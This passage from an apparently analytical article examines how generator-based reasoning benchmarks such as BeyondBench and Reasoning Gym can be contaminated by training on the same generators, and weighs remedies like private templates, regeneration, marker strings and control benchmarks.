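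Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BEYONDBENCH*, make a more careful argument, based on probability. Their benchmark generates problems for 44 tasks, from adding up lists of numbers to solving Sudoku. Suppose a generator can produce M different problems, all equally likely, and a model trains on N random draws from them. The chance that at least one of n test items appears in training is

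P = 1 − (1 − n/M)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−nN/M)

If there are more than 10¹⁵ possible problems and fewer than 10¹² training examples, the chance that a given test item also appears in the training data by accident is below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a test of 1,000 items has about a 63% chance of containing at least one repeat. But the expected number of repeats is only about one, which could change the score by no more than about 0.1 points. Accidental repeats should be even rarer in practice, because most real training text doesn't consist of these problems.

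Two of the argument's assumptions are less safe. The figure of 10¹⁵ counts combinations of settings and random seeds, and different combinations can produce the same problem. Billions of random seeds would still give only 22,380 versions of the pencil problem. One BeyondBench task is to place queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, with 4 to 12 squares per side. That makes only nine problems unless the generator adds further constraints. BeyondBench puts the number of problems for this task at more than 10¹² in one place and more than 10³⁰ in another. If the true total were close to 10¹², each test item would have a 63% chance of repeating a problem from 10¹² training draws.

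The other assumption is that training examples are random draws. BeyondBench's code is public, and its standard test uses the random seed 42. Anyone who runs the code with that seed and the same settings gets the same test problems. This could happen by accident, because programmers often choose 42 as a random seed.

Fresh sampling makes answers hard to look up. With web search, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 16 to 17 points on three fixed mathematics tests, but by at most 1.5 points on BeyondBench's hard tasks.

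It offers much less protection against training on other problems from the same generator. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues generated 66,000 training problems with the random seed 123, fine-tuned five models on them, and tested those models on the standard set. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 36.1% to 57.4%. The first fifth of the training problems was enough to bring it to 48.7%. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 89.2% on the easy tasks, from 30.3% to 68.4% on the medium ones, and from 16.4% to 28.6% on the hard ones.

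The researchers take these results as evidence that their benchmark resists manipulation, since training directly on the MATH test raised the same model's score from 52.4% to 97.8%. They say the benchmark protects only against memorizing exact problems, and that learning a general strategy from similar problems is "genuine algorithmic learning", which the benchmark is meant to measure.

This is a fair reply if an evaluator wants to know whether a model can solve Sudoku. But many readers will take the score as a sign of general reasoning ability, and the reported gains are all on BeyondBench's own tasks. The researchers compared training mixtures and concluded that skills did not transfer between the difficulty levels.

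Testing on problems from a different generator can help show whether a model's skill is specific to the generator it trained on. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes a system of two coupled language models that trained on newly generated logic-grid puzzles, 10,000 in each of 40 rounds. It solved 93.2% of fresh puzzles from the same generator but only 64.7% of ZebraLogic. ZebraLogic's puzzles have a different format and may be harder, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much of the skill was specific to the generator. Still, an evaluator who used only fresh puzzles from the training generator would have rated the system much higher.

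*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) gives evidence for the other side. Reinforcement learning on problems from a logic generator raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 64.7% to 75.1% on a sample of ZebraLogic in multiple-choice form. Accuracy was about 62% in control runs whose rewards did not depend on correct answers, so the model had learned something that transferred to another generator's puzzles. But fine-tuning on the same data cut accuracy to 4.1%, so transfer also depends on the training method.

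### Generators already used for training

Developers now routinely train models on public generators. In reinforcement learning, they use "environments" that set tasks and score the results. *RLVE* (2025) defines an environment as an input template, a program that generates problems and a program that checks answers. A benchmark template has nearly the same parts. *SynLogic* (2025) offers 35 generated logic tasks for training, including Sudoku, which is also one of BeyondBench's hard tasks. *TRON* (2026) extends the approach to images, with 520 environments.

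*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA model, lists Reasoning Gym among the training data. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the company has since published the model's training environments and connected its own training software to Reasoning Gym, so other developers can easily train on it too.

Some researchers use the same generators for testing. The *reasoning gym* package page lists both Nemotron 3 Super and OptimalThinkingBench, a benchmark from Meta, among the library's users. *GVPO++* (2026) uses the library's 104 tasks for both training and testing, with 250 training questions and 10 test questions per task. This is a reasonable way to compare training methods, but it is weak evidence that a model's skills generalize, because the model has trained on 250 questions from the same generator as each test question.

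Duplicates from generators are also hard to find. A training environment can create a problem, use it once and discard it, leaving no text to search. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their search did not cover the latest synthetic data from such environments. An auditor would have to compare the generators to detect this kind of overlap.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main cost |
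|---|---|---|
| Private templates | Keeps developers from training on the generator's output | Outsiders can't reproduce the test or check it for errors |
| Regeneration at each test | Makes remembered answers less useful | Scores change with the draw; model-written variants need new review |
| New seed problems over time | Replaces methods that models have practised | Writing new seeds is expensive, and editions differ in difficulty |
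| Marker string | Helps developers filter out copied files | Almost nothing, but it fails if someone copies the problems without it |
| Control benchmark | Shows whether a gain extends beyond one test | A second test to run, and a good control is hard to find |

Regenerating problems from templates takes little labour, but it makes scores harder to compare. GPT-4o's scores varied by about 7 points across GSM-Symbolic's 50 sets. To compare a new model fairly with an old one, an evaluator has to run both on the same set, which is impossible once a company has withdrawn the old model. Using many variants per template reduces the variation between sets.

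If language models write the variants, the main cost is the labour of checking them. Singh and colleagues can generate fresh variants on every run, but they also released three fixed sets that people had checked. Those sets contained 4,646 variants before the strictness filter, so with two reviewers per variant, the check took at least 9,292 readings. An evaluator who wanted the same assurance for each fresh set would have to pay for a new review.

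New seed problems are the most thorough replacement because they can require methods that the old ones didn't, but they also add the most chance variation. In the earlier example of 100 families with 50 variants each, a score of 80% had a standard error of about 2.9 points. The difference between scores on two editions with separate seeds would have a standard error of about 4.1 points, so a model's score could change by 8 points by chance alone. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest drawing items at random from a growing pool instead of continually replacing them. If some items stay in use, evaluators can link the editions, but those items are also the most likely to leak.

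A marker string is a long random text that a builder puts in every file of a benchmark. Developers can search their data for the string and remove the files that contain it, and outsiders can test whether a model completes it. The method depends on developers' cooperation, and it can't detect a retold problem or the output of another generator.

A control benchmark can help reveal contamination, though it doesn't prevent it. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting one from the same subject, on which the model scores well above chance. The conclusion can depend on which control is used. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Reasoning Gym's mathematics tasks, its accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH but only from 76.2% to 76.7% on GSM8K, well within the margin of error. Reporting several controls is safer, because an evaluator who used only MATH would conclude that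 the training had broad benefits, while one who used only GSM8K would conclude that it had almost none.

For a template benchmark meant to measure general ability, the best compromise is probably to delay publication. The builder keeps the current templates and random seed private, has independent experts check them under a confidentiality agreement, and publishes a few sample variants. When a new edition comes out, the builder releases everything from the old one, including the code and the random seed, so that others can reproduce the scores and look for errors.

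The builder can also show that nobody chose a convenient draw after seeing the results, by publishing a hash of the random seed before testing. A hash is a short code that anyone can recompute from the seed but can't practically reverse. The seed has to be a long random number, because anyone could find a seed like 42 by trying small numbers in turn.

This much secrecy makes less sense for a test of common tasks, such as MBPP's short programs, because training on them makes a model more useful. The builder can publish the templates as training material and say that the score measures only those tasks.
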